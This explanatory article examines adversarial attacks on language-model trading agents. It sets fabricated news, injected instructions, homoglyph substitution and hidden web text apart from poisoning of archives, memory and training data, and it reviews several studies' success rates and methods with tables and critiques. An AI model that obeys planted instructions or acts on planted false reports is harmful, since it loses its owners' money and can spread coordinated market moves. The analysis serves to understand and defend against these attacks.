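# Adversarial inputs to language-model trading agents, and how they differ from data poisoning

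## How a trading agent decides, and how evasion differs from poisoning

A trading agent is a system in which a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue text) reads market data and written material and issues, or directly shapes, decisions to buy, sell or hold. Much of what it reads comes from outside sources such as news sites, social networks, forums and data vendors. Anyone who controls some of that material can try to change what the agent trades, and security researchers call an input built for this purpose adversarial. Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning or when someone fills the archive that the agent will search. Both can make the agent place the same bad order, but they differ in how long the fault lasts, how many other agents share it and what the operator has to repair.

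### From market data to an order

An example agent holds 50 shares of Norvale, an invented bank, and decides once a day whether to trade. Each morning, the software around the model fetches the day's headlines and posts about Norvale, along with a market snapshot containing the opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume, and a few indicators computed from them, such as a moving average. It then searches an archive of older articles and company filings for the few that best match the question. It also opens the agent's own notes, where last week's entry might record that the agent bought because of strong earnings and plans to sell if a regulator intervenes. The software combines all of this into one long text, puts the operator's standing instructions at the start, and sends it to the model. The model returns a short structured answer, such as "sell, 50 shares", which the software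 turns into an order at the broker.

Many agents have no archive or memory. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested about the simplest agent that could work. It consists of 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old OpenAI model. The agent takes in a market snapshot and a block of text, and returns an action, a share count and two exit prices, one to take a profit and one to cap a loss. Wang and Saxena argue that this is the realistic set-up for retail traders, because an agent that makes many calls can take minutes per decision, and by then the news is stale. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline that splits the work among analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, each a language model with its own instructions. These models pass reports along until the last one decides.

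Retail customers can now connect such agents to real brokerage accounts. Robinhood (2026) announced its version on 27 May. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's accounts, including positions and order history, but can trade only in a dedicated account. It trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says trade approvals are on by default but does not specify whether this applies to agents connected from outside. It also says Robinhood does not supervise or audit third-party agents. Citing Robinhood's figures, The Information reported that the company's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts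 by early July.

Wang and Saxena's statement that Interactive Brokers and Public.com "have followed" Robinhood is only half right. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes an AI that drafts trade instructions, which "never become orders automatically". A false headline can still distort the draft, but the customer reviews and submits every order. Public.com is closer to Robinhood. Its guide *Using the Public Hosted MCP Server* warns that a trade placed through a connected agent is a real order with real money, and tells customers to check the details before they confirm. One of its sample prompts asks for a share of Nvidia at the market price.

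An early list of tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* included ones for fetching quotes, reading positions, and simulating, placing and cancelling orders, but none for fetching news. The broker supplied the numbers, and the customer's AI application found the text elsewhere. A broker in that position can see an order but not the headline that led to it.

### The decision as a formula

The whole process fits on one line:

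a = π_θ(m, x, R(S), h)

- *a* is the decision: an action (buy, sell or hold) and a quantity.
- *m* is market data: prices, volumes and indicators, together with the account's own holdings.
- *x* is fresh text, the headlines and posts of the day.
- *S* is a store of documents, and *R(S)* is the handful that a search of the store returns.
- *h* is memory, the notes and past decisions that the agent keeps and rereads.
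- *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training on a body of data *D* has fixed.
- *π* is the rule, set by those weights, that turns the four inputs into a decision.

Wang and Saxena write their agent as π(m, x), which is enough for an agent with no archive or memory. The extra terms for archive and memory matter because each is another thing an attacker can target.

Evasion means altering *m* or *x* so that an unchanged model decides differently. Retrieval-data poisoning means planting false documents in *S*, and memory poisoning means planting false records in *h*. Training-data poisoning means corrupting *D* so that training produces different weights *θ*, which then affect later decisions. It is the only one of these attacks that changes the model rather than the information the model works from.

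*R* depends on the agent's query to the store, although the notation doesn't show this, so a planted document has no effect unless a search returns it. The formula also omits the operator's standing instructions. An attacker who rewrites those is already inside the system, and Na and colleagues treat that attacker as a separate adversary with strictly more access than one who can only publish on the web.

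### One false sentence in four places

Suppose somebody falsely writes that the banking regulator has suspended Norvale's licence. The effect on the agent depends on where the claim appears.

| Where the sentence sits | When it acts | How long it lasts | Who else it reaches | What needs cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live feed (*x*) | At the next decision that reads the feed | Until the item drops out of the feed | Every agent on the same feed, at about the same moment | Nothing inside the agent, though the operator must block the source and deal with the trade |
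| Archive (*S*) | Whenever a search returns the document, perhaps months later | Until somebody deletes it | Every agent that searches the same archive | The document, its copies and its entries in the search index |
| Memory (*h*) | Whenever the agent rereads its notes, often at every decision | Until somebody corrects the note or it expires | Usually this agent alone | The note, and any later notes that build on it |
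| Training set (*D*) | Once training is over, when a decision touches what the model learned | As long as the weights stay in use | Every user of the model, or of a model derived from it | The data, and then the weights, by retraining or by changing the model |

Of the four placements, an attack through the live feed does the least harm to the agent but possibly the most to the market. The sentence may be gone by the next day, and the model is undamaged. But the agent has still sold its 50 shares, and the next day's snapshot will show that it owns none. Wang and Saxena also point out that many agents read the same feeds under nearly identical instructions, so one post can push them all into the same trade at once. The other three placements don't have this simultaneous effect. Agents search an archive at different times and with different questions, and a private note reaches no other agent.

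A false sentence in an archive may not affect the agent until the agent looks up Norvale's regulatory history, but by then no headline contradicts it and no human reader is following the story. Operators can at least remove the sentence without changing the model. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a list of security risks kept by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database so that operators can adjust it without retraining.

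The sentence is usually stored in memory without its source. A note that reads "Norvale: licence suspended, avoid" does not include the name of the account that posted the claim, and the agent has no obvious reason to doubt a note it apparently wrote itself. Suppose the agent then declines to buy Norvale twenty times over a month and records each refusal. An operator who deletes only the original false note leaves twenty others that are based on it.

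The example fits the training set least well. One sentence among trillions of words would most likely leave no trace in the weights. Even if the model did learn it, fresh evidence might override it. Wang and Saxena cite studies in which models dropped what they had learned in favour of outside text that merely looked coherent. An attacker with access to *D* therefore has more reason to plant many examples that teach a habit, such as a lasting distrust of one company, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This is worth the effort because the attack can affect many applications. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe how a small number of general models serve a wide range of applications, how developers scrape training data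 from sources that attackers can buy their way into, and how a backdoor can persist after a customer has trained the model further for its own use. They add that finding poisoned items in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

Replaying the bad decision on clean inputs helps an operator tell which row of the table applies. If the agent makes the same error again, the feed didn't cause it, and the fault may be in the weights.

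### Prompt injection describes how text works

The planted sentence could also be a command rather than a claim, telling the agent to disregard its strategy and sell. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model obeys as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who can write to the data can try to hide an instruction in it. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command.

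Prompt injection can be either evasion or poisoning, because those categories depend on where the command is located. A command in a post that the agent reads today is evasion, one in an archived document is retrieval-data poisoning, and one in the agent's memory notes is memory poisoning. All three are also prompt injection. A command in training data is not, because the model learns from the text during training instead of carrying out the command, and what it learns shows up in its behavior later.

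Instead of injecting a command, an attacker can fabricate evidence, which is a false statement that contains no instruction and works because the agent is meant to act on such statements. Wang and Saxena call this "information injection". Na and colleagues ran one attack of each type against the analysts in their pipeline. For the news analyst, they replaced the headline and body of some articles with an invented story that favoured the trade they wanted. For the social-media analyst, they left genuine posts unchanged and appended directives. Both attacks altered *x*, so both are evasion, but a defence that stops one may well miss the other. A filter that looks for commands would find none in an invented news story, and an agent that sells on a false report that a bank has lost its licence is doing what its operator built it to do. In Wang and Saxena's benchmark, fabricated news changed decisions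 far more often than injected commands did.

### When the feed is also the archive

Many pipelines would sensibly keep what they read. If the software files every incoming headline in a searchable store, a single attack can involve both evasion and retrieval-data poisoning. On Monday, the false report about Norvale arrives in *x* and the agent sells, which is evasion. By Thursday the report is no longer in the feed, but the agent searches for background on Norvale and retrieves it through *R(S)*. This is retrieval-data poisoning, and it required no further action from the attacker.

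It seems best to classify adversarial text by the route it took to the decision, even though one post can change class during the week. Each label then corresponds to a repair. Blocking the offending account on Monday ends the evasion but leaves the archive unchanged. A published correction may not help much either, because it enters the archive as a separate document and a search can return the false report without it.

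This case also weakens the distinction Wang and Saxena draw between their own attack, which requires a public account, and the poisoning of retrieval stores, which requires write access to a curated collection. The distinction holds when someone edits the collection. If the pipeline stores whatever it reads, anyone who can post publicly has write access, so an attacker with only a public account can also get the lasting effect of poisoning. The agent may also summarise Monday's report in its notes, and an operator who later trains a model on the accumulated archive will carry the sentence into *D*.

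Backdoor attacks have features of both poisoning and evasion, because the attacker first poisons the training data and later places the trigger in an input. Discussing predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature requires control of both training data and inputs.

### What NIST, OWASP and the trading papers call these attacks

Two trading papers use "poisoning" for attacks that count as evasion under these definitions. Wang and Saxena use "fact poisoning" for false news that an agent reads when it decides. Na and colleagues use "data poisoning" for the replaced articles described above, which made up a tenth of the material in their main setting. Neither group retrained a model, and the false text reached the agent as that day's news. The usage is understandable because the data are bad, but it may lead an operator to audit the training set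 when the false text is in the news the agent reads. Wang and Saxena do distinguish training-data poisoning, which they exclude from their study.

NIST's taxonomy gives the clearest distinction between evasion and poisoning, but only for predictive systems, which sort inputs into classes or estimate a number. In these systems, poisoning happens during training and evasion happens after the model has gone into use. The taxonomy treats generative systems, which produce text or images, separately, and its index of attacks on them has no entry for evasion. The index lists data poisoning, direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, among others. It ties indirect prompt injection to what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at runtime.

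A trading agent falls between NIST's predictive and generative categories. It uses a generative model for a predictive task, sorting each day into buy, sell or hold, and Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models may be used for tasks such as sentiment analysis. This is a fair reason to apply the term "evasion" to trading agents, though it fits some attacks better than others. In the NIST description, an evasion attack starts from a genuine sample and changes it slightly, often too slightly for people to notice. A headline with a swapped character fits that well. A wholly invented article has no genuine original, so it counts as evasion only under the broader test of whether somebody altered the input while the model stayed the same. Under NIST's generative headings, the invented article would have to be classed as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource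 that the model reads, although the article gives no instruction.

OWASP sorts by risk to an application, and its categories overlap more. The 2025 entry on data and model poisoning covers manipulated data for pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and embedding, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Embedding is part of how a retrieval store works, so the entry partly covers *S* as well as *D*. A separate entry covers weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in applications that retrieve documents. In one of the poisoning entry's example scenarios, the attacker uses prompt injection. The "misinformation" entry concerns false statements that models produce, so it does not cover fake news that a trading agent reads.

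OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August. According to SC Media, the new list ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, misinformation seventh, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Invicti, a security vendor, says the prompt-injection entry now covers persistence in memory, which would put at least some memory poisoning there. How much of the rest belongs under prompt injection depends on how literally one reads the definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It is debatable whether a false report that makes a trading agent sell fits this description, because the developer did intend the agent to sell on reports of that type. A definition based on whether the text works as an instruction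 avoids this problem.

### Two ways to count a successful attack

Studies compare the agent's decision under attack with its clean decision, which is the one it makes on the same day from unaltered input. The attack success rate is the share of attacked decisions that change in the way the study counts as success. The two trading papers define success differently.

Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the quantity as a successful attack, because an attacker can profit from any change he can predict, for instance by selling the stock short before the agent dumps it. They take the clean decision from a run at temperature 0 (temperature sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and in the main evaluation repeat each attack ten times at temperature 0.1. Na and colleagues fix a target, buy or sell, and count only changes to that target. They exclude days on which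 the clean decision already was the target.

Ten invented days show how far apart the two counts can lie. The attacker wants the agent to sell.

| Clean decision | Decision under attack | Days | Any change? | Change to the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 100 | Sell 100 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Buy 100 | Hold | 1 | Yes | No |
| Buy 100 | Buy 60 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Hold | Sell 100 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
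| Hold | Hold | 3 | No | No |
| Sell 100 | Hold | 1 | Yes | Left out |
| Sell 100 | Sell 100 | 1 | No | Left out |

If any change in the agent's decision counts as a success, the attack succeeds on 6 days out of 10, or 60%. If only a change to the attacker's target decision counts, it succeeds on 3 days out of 8, or 37.5%. The six successes under the first measure include a day on which the agent would have made the sale the attacker wanted, but did not because of the attack.

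The any-change rate can be lower than the target rate. If the clean agent sells on eight of ten days and buys on the other two, and the attack only turns both purchases into sales, the any-change rate is 20% and the target rate is 100%. Converting one rate into the other requires the day-by-day decisions, so the two papers' figures should not be compared directly. In Na and colleagues' data, the choice of denominator alone changes the result. They had 305 observations (five assets on 61 trading days each), of which 225 were open to an attack that aimed at a sale. Their false articles succeeded on 21.8% of those 225, or about 49, which would be 16% of all 305.

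Another weakness of the any-change count is that it includes the quantity, so a share count that varies slightly between runs registers as a success even if the planted text had no effect. Repeating the clean input at temperature 0.1 would show how much the output varies without an attack, and the rate under attack is most informative when that baseline can be subtracted. Neither count measures financial effect. Na and colleagues also replayed the attacked decisions on historical prices, and the attacks that flipped the most decisions were not the ones that cost the portfolio the most.

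## Headlines altered in ways people cannot see

Researchers misled stock predictors with doctored posts before anyone connected large language models to brokerage accounts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three small neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. Twitter users could quote other people's tweets but not edit them, so the attack added a quote tweet that repeated a genuine post with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In one example, a post about the mining company BHP mentioned details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The copy replaced "filled" with "exercised", and the prediction changed from a rise to a fall. People can see an edit like that, but many would take it for a mistake.

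Xie and colleagues added one tweet with one word changed, which reversed 11.8% to 19.7% of the models' correct predictions, depending on the model and the search method. Random edits reversed 4.5% to 11.9%. In a two-year trading simulation with one of the models, the portfolio fell to 75% of its starting value without the attack and to 43% with it.

In the experiments discussed in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, the search for the best word used the victim model's gradients (which show how its output responds to small changes in the input) and its prediction error. The experiments therefore don't establish one researcher's claim in the article that an attacker doesn't need access to the investor's model. According to the article, academics created the models and traders probably did not use them directly.

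In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a 93.4% success rate for fluent adversarial text against financial language models such as FinBERT, a small model that classifies financial text as good or bad news. A misclassification can cause financial losses only if a system trades on it.

### A price forecast and a headline score

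Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, put FinBERT inside a complete simulated trading system and measured the damage in money. Rizvani's earlier work had attacked a system that traded on price forecasts alone. The new one adds headlines, and computes one number per stock per day:

Σ = w_p·Δ + w_n·s̄

- *Δ* is the price change that the system expects by tomorrow, as a fraction of today's price. A separate neural network forecasts it from the last 50 days of prices and volumes.
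- *s̄* is the headline sentiment. A language model matches each headline to a company, and FinBERT scores it from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). The software takes the mean of each day's scores and then averages the last seven days.
- *w_p* and *w_n* are weights that add up to 1.

The system buys the stock if Σ is above a threshold, sells it short if Σ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. Orders go through when the market opens the next day. Rizvani and colleagues tuned the weights, the threshold and the position size on earlier data, then left them fixed.

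The language model here receives no prices and does not choose orders, so this is a narrower trading agent than the ones in the previous section. It still counts as one because the model's score directly affects every order. The score may even affect orders more than the forecast does, since the two terms are on different scales. A forecast rise of 1% makes *Δ* only 0.01, while a run of good news can easily make *s̄* 0.5. Unless the tuning made *w_n* very small, the headlines dominate the sum.

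The simulation started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks, including Nvidia, Tesla, Apple and Exxon Mobil, for 14 months from February 2024. With unaltered headlines, its cumulative return (total gain as a share of starting capital) was 19.22%, after commission and an allowance for imperfect execution prices. A version that used only the price forecast returned 7.9%. The headlines therefore accounted for more than half of the profit, so an attacker who can alter them could greatly reduce it.

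### Homoglyphs and hidden text

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different computer code. The Cyrillic capital "А" looks like the Latin "A" on a screen, but software that compares the two finds no match. Language models also work from these codes, processing text in short pieces called tokens. A foreign letter inside a familiar name breaks it into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. In the first of the two attacks, Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes. The model that matches headlines to companies had instructions to answer "unrecognized" if it found no confident match. Rizvani and colleagues call the result misrouting, but in their worked example the headlines drop out of the calculation instead of reaching the wrong company.

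The second attack hides text in a web page's code that browsers don't display. Rizvani and colleagues added a short phrase about losses and layoffs to each headline this way. A reader would see the original headline, but a program that takes the headline from the page's code would also pick up the phrase and pass it to FinBERT. The phrase is fabricated evidence rather than an instruction, although prompt injections are often hidden in the same place.

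Both attacks are evasion, since they change only the fresh text *x*. The attacker needs to know one of the stocks the system trades and control its headlines for a day, for example by being a rogue editor, breaking into the publishing process, or intercepting the news on its way to the trading system. That is much more access than the public account Wang and Saxena's attacker needs. Rizvani and colleagues edited headlines from Refinitiv, a commercial news vendor, after receiving them, so the experiment shows how the system responds to an altered headline but not how easily an attacker could deliver one.

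### Nvidia on 1 August 2024

The paper lists FinBERT's scores for nine headlines about Nvidia from one day, so readers can follow the hidden-text attack through the formula. The scores for the unaltered headlines ran from −0.290 to 0.908, with a mean of 0.50. Adding the hidden phrase lowered the mean to −0.89. Seven scores went from positive to negative, and the two that were already negative fell further.

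Rizvani and colleagues describe the daily sentiment as moving from positive to strongly negative. That is true of the day's mean, but the system trades on the seven-day average, which moves much less:

(−0.893 − 0.499) / 7 ≈ −0.20

The average is 0.20 lower on the day of the attack and on each of the following six days, whatever the news on those days. On the eighth day it returns to the value it would have had anyway. (The clean system had failed to match one of the nine headlines to Nvidia. Leaving that one out still gives a shift of 0.20.)

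The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that Nvidia's other six daily means were all 0.30.

| Headlines on 1 August | Mean for the day | Seven-day average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| With hidden text | −0.89 | 0.13 |
| With homoglyphs, if a day without headlines counts as 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| With homoglyphs, if a day without headlines is left out | None | 0.30 |

In this example, the average stays positive even with the hidden text. Whether the system trades differently depends on the threshold and on what the price forecast adds. An agent that decides immediately from a single day's headlines lacks the protection of that average, although it might also read the story below the headline and notice that it mentions no layoffs.

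The altered headlines keep affecting the system after the attacker has finished, because each decision takes in the past week of headlines. An operator who inspects the system on 5 August, four days after the attack ends, would find its assessment of Nvidia still too negative and might suspect poisoning. The attack is still an adversarial input, because the altered headlines are part of the current input *x*, the attacker planted nothing in an archive or in the agent's notes, and the weights never changed. The system recovers without repair once the seven-day window moves past the altered headlines.

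An operator who replays the bad decision on clean input has to clean everything the decision was based on, which here means all seven days. Replacing only the headlines of 5 August would reproduce the error and wrongly suggest that the fault is in the weights.

The account's value takes longer to recover than the average does. In the paper's simulation, the account that received the altered Nvidia headlines was still worth less than the one that received the unaltered headlines when the test ended in April 2025.

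### What one attacked day cost

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for each stock on each day it had at least one headline. They altered only that stock's headlines on that day and compared the final return with the clean 19.22%. They counted about 8,000 attacks.

Homoglyphs prevented the system from matching 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1%) to the right company and lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points. On $1 million, that is a reduction of $36,700, or about a fifth of the profit without the attack, from altering one day's headlines about one stock. Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the final return by an average of 3.18 points. This attack can't reverse a headline that is already bad news, so 65.6% understates how often the hidden text changed the sentiment score.

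The largest drop was 17.7 points, from altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, which cut the return for the whole period to about 1.5%. Both attacks caused the same drop on that day, presumably because they changed the same order in the same way. One day later, homoglyphs in Nvidia headlines raised the final return by 4.58 points. An attacker who wants to lower the return will usually succeed, but 22.7% of the hidden-text attacks did not lower it at all.

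The attacked system still made an average profit of 15.5%, compared with 19.2% without the attack. Rizvani and colleagues consider this the insidious part, because an owner who sees a profit has no obvious reason to ask why it wasn't higher.

Rizvani and colleagues state in their abstract that the attacks reduce annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. This slightly overstates the annual loss, because the returns are cumulative over 14 months. Converted to yearly rates, the clean return is about 16.3% and the worst attacked return about 1.3%, a difference of 15 points. The same conversion reduces the mean loss from homoglyphs from 3.7 points to about 3.1.

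The 99.1% should also be compared with the failure rate on unaltered headlines. In a later comparison of models in the paper, the FinBERT system's matching accuracy was 90.0% on unaltered headlines and 0.9% under attack. If both figures cover the same headlines, about one in ten would have failed anyway, and the attack accounts for a drop of 89 percentage points. Matching still fails almost completely under attack, but the 90.0% accuracy without it seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that a manual check of roughly 7,000 matches found no errors.

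The size of the financial loss is harder to accept at face value. If the system puts a tenth of its capital into each stock, it would have to miss a move of about 37% in one stock to lose 3.67% of the whole portfolio. Large US companies don't move that much on an average day. Most of the loss must therefore come from later trades. Rizvani and colleagues say that one changed order alters how much money is available for the next ones, with effects that cascade through the rest of the test. This could well happen in a real account, but it makes the loss depend heavily on this particular portfolio and stretch of the market. Two of the most extreme results, −17.7 and +4.58 points, came from consecutive days near the start, when a changed order had over a year to affect later trades.

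The paper compares each attacked run with the clean run, but it has no control runs with one order changed at random. If random changes also caused an average loss of two or three points, most of the damage would come from the simulated portfolio's fragility rather than the choice of headline.

For FinBERT, the paper reports that homoglyphs changed the system's decision on 100% of attacked days, which is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Because the rule has a threshold, some attacks should leave the decision unchanged. If a day's only headline is nearly neutral, losing it barely moves a seven-day average, so it would be surprising if the order changed every time.

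### Nine other models

Rizvani and colleagues then replaced FinBERT with nine other models. Two were built for finance (FinGPT and FinLLaMA), and the other seven are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google. They ran these tests in July and August 2025, so the general-purpose models are all old by now. "Days affected" is the share of attacked days on which the attack changed the outcome of the trading simulation. The drop is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

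| Model | Headlines matched, clean | Headlines matched, homoglyphs | Drop | Days affected, homoglyphs | Headlines reversed, hidden text | Days affected, hidden text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 96.7 | 88.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.5 | 50.0 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 46.8 |
| o3 Pro | 95.0 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 86.4 | 51.2 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4 | 35.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 80.7 | 61.0 |
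| 4o | 94.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 45.0 | 60.4 |
| 4o-mini | 89.4 | 14.1 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 46.0 | 76.1 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3 | 12.1 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 86.0 | 80.3 |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9 | 11.2 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| FinGPT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| FinBERT | 90.0 | 0.9 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 77.3 |

In the matching results, OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, lost only 8 points to homoglyphs, while the finance models lost 80 or more. Rizvani and colleagues say o3's reasoning let it notice the Cyrillic letters and correct for them. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation per answer, lost 49 points.

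In the trading simulations, homoglyphs changed returns, up or down, by an average of 0.5 points for o3, 2.0 for GPT-5 and around 4 for the finance models, which appears to confirm the ranking. But the share of days affected by homoglyphs can't count as independent confirmation of the drop in matching accuracy, because the two figures are equal to the first decimal place for every model except FinBERT. The accuracy figure is based on headlines, while the other is based on days when a threshold rule produced a different result, after averaging over a week and adding a price forecast. Nine exact agreements would be very unlikely if the researchers had measured the two separately, so they most likely calculated one from the other.

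The hidden-text columns raise a similar doubt. The phrase reversed about as many headlines for o3 as for GPT-5 (40% and 43%), and it lowered o3's scores by far more on average (0.90 against 0.10). o3's trading should therefore suffer at least as much, but the paper reports effects on 9.1% of days for o3 and 46.8% for GPT-5. For 4o-mini, the average score rose by 0.02, yet the attack supposedly affected 76.1% of days. In all nine rows, the share of days affected is one to three percentage points higher for hidden text than for homoglyphs, although the two attacks work on different parts of the system and the models handle them very differently.

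It seems reasonable to rely on the counts of unmatched and reversed headlines and to give the portfolio results for the nine other models little weight. On those counts, o3 was resistant to homoglyphs and only somewhat less exposed than most to hidden text. The prompt for scoring sentiment may have played a part in the latter. It told the models that headlines might contain web markup, which could have led them to treat the hidden phrase as ordinary content. (An appendix to the paper says that the prompts never mention markup, but the prompt it prints does.)

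The o3 version is more resistant to homoglyphs, but on clean headlines it returned 16.8%, 2.4 percentage points less than the FinBERT version. Even if homoglyphs did not reduce its return, switching to it would raise the expected return only if the chance of one average attack during the 14 months were above about two in three. Rizvani and colleagues built a cheaper defense against that attack, a character filter that turns the Cyrillic letters they used back into Latin ones.

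Newer models may be better at undoing homoglyphs, at least when the original text is familiar. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried to write homework questions that chatbots would get wrong. Simple substitutions mostly failed. ChatGPT and Gemini solved a textbook problem even after look-alikes had replaced nearly every character, probably because the problem was in their training data and they could reconstruct it. So the researchers added something that wasn't in the textbook version, such as a factor of 7, and replaced only that character with a look-alike the chatbots could not identify. ChatGPT solved the problem as though the 7 weren't there.

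Homework differs from finance, but the mechanism suggests which headlines are at risk. A model can probably restore a disguised "Nvidia" from the rest of the sentence. It would have more trouble with the name of a small company it has rarely read about, or with a disguised digit in an earnings figure, which it can't infer from its training. The ten large companies in Rizvani and colleagues' portfolio may therefore be an easy case for a current model.

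Text can also consist entirely of characters that don't show on a screen. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid instructions this way and tested five models, including GPT-5.2. Without tools, no model followed the hidden text in more than 16.9% of answers. With a tool for running code, the highest rate was 71.2%, but most of that came from prompts that explained how to decode the characters. When the prompt gave no hint, as would be the case for an attacker who controls only a headline, the rate stayed at or below 11% even with the tool.

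### What 27 practitioners thought

To check whether their scenario was realistic, Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 people in financial technology to answer a questionnaire in September 2025, after the experiments. They received 27 valid responses, about half from quantitative researchers. Nineteen respondents said using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry, and nine said they used AI to score news sentiment or planned to. Asked how realistic it was for manipulated or malicious news to mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, 15 said somewhat realistic, nine said very realistic, two said unrealistic, and one was unsure.

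The researchers chose whom to contact, and they don't claim that their small sample represents the industry. The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because an ordinary hoax is also manipulated news that can mislead an AI system. A respondent could agree without believing that anyone would swap letters or hide phrases in a headline. The answers are better evidence of worry about false news in general than of worry about these two attacks.

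Sixteen of the 27 respondents said data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for trading models. For firms that rely on these providers, the danger depends on what the provider does to a headline, and Rizvani and colleagues do not know whether providers remove look-alike characters or hidden text. A provider that delivers plain text without the page's code might remove the hidden phrase but leave the Cyrillic letters. Firms that collect headlines from websites themselves are more exposed, since most of the scraping tools the researchers checked keep hidden text and none corrects look-alike characters by default.

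## Fabricated news that the agent takes as evidence

At about 1:08 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account posted a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly erasing $136.5 billion of market value (Reuters, *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet*, 2013). AP announced at 1:12 p.m. that the tweet was false, and the market quickly recovered (Associated Press, 2013). The U.S. Department of Justice later announced charges against members of a group that supported Syria's government (*Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*). The alleged offences include a false tweet that matches this one, although the announcement does not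 name AP.

It is unclear how much of the selling came from software that had read the tweet. Some trading programs at the time already processed news by adding up scores for the good or bad words in an article (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, said the first high-frequency trading firms reacted only after 15 seconds, which is very slow for programs that normally respond within milliseconds. He thought people made the first trades and the programs then followed the falling price. According to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (Karppi and Crawford, 2015), it is difficult to make causal claims about the algorithms because events moved so fast and the firms keep their programs secret.

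Unlike the 2013 hoax, a rumour in April 2025 moved the market without coming from a trusted account. According to Roberts (2025), an anonymous X account called Walter Bloomberg posted a rumour of a pause in US tariffs, and the S&P 500 rose more than 7%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the White House called the story fake. Wang and Saxena studied how a language-model agent responds to a false post from an account with no authority.

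### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in these experiments can post on public sites such as X, Reddit or an investor forum, but has no other access. He doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its instructions are, and he can't take over an outlet like AP. The experiments assume that the agent's news software picks up his post, so they measure only what happens after that.

The agent is the 130-line program around GPT-4o-mini. Its instructions are to follow the price trend, measured by moving averages, and to hold one position at a time. Wang and Saxena gave it real market data for 15 US stocks, from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum, which makes optical components. In the main tests, where the agent owned no shares, they then added one piece of text to its news and checked whether its action or share count changed.

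The main test compared five kinds of fabrication with four kinds of instruction-style text. Each kind had five wordings, and each wording was tested ten times on every stock, for a total of 3,750 runs with fabrications and 3,000 with instruction-style text.

| Added text | What it contains | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False event | A specific event, such as the arrest of the chief executive | 79.1% |
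| Fake indicator panel | Invented technical readings that favour buying | 64.8% |
| False agreement | Several supposed sources that reach the same conclusion | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few chosen facts, presented as all that matters | 52.5% |
| Market mood | A claim that opinion about the stock has shifted, without facts | 50.7% |
| **All fabrications** | | **61.7%** |
| False authority | A claim to a role that the agent should obey | 22.8% |
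| Changed instructions | An order to disregard earlier instructions | 16.9% |
| Rule bypass | An attempt to get around the agent's trading rules | 8.9% |
| Tool misuse | An attempt to make the agent misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| **All instruction-style text** | | **13.8%** |

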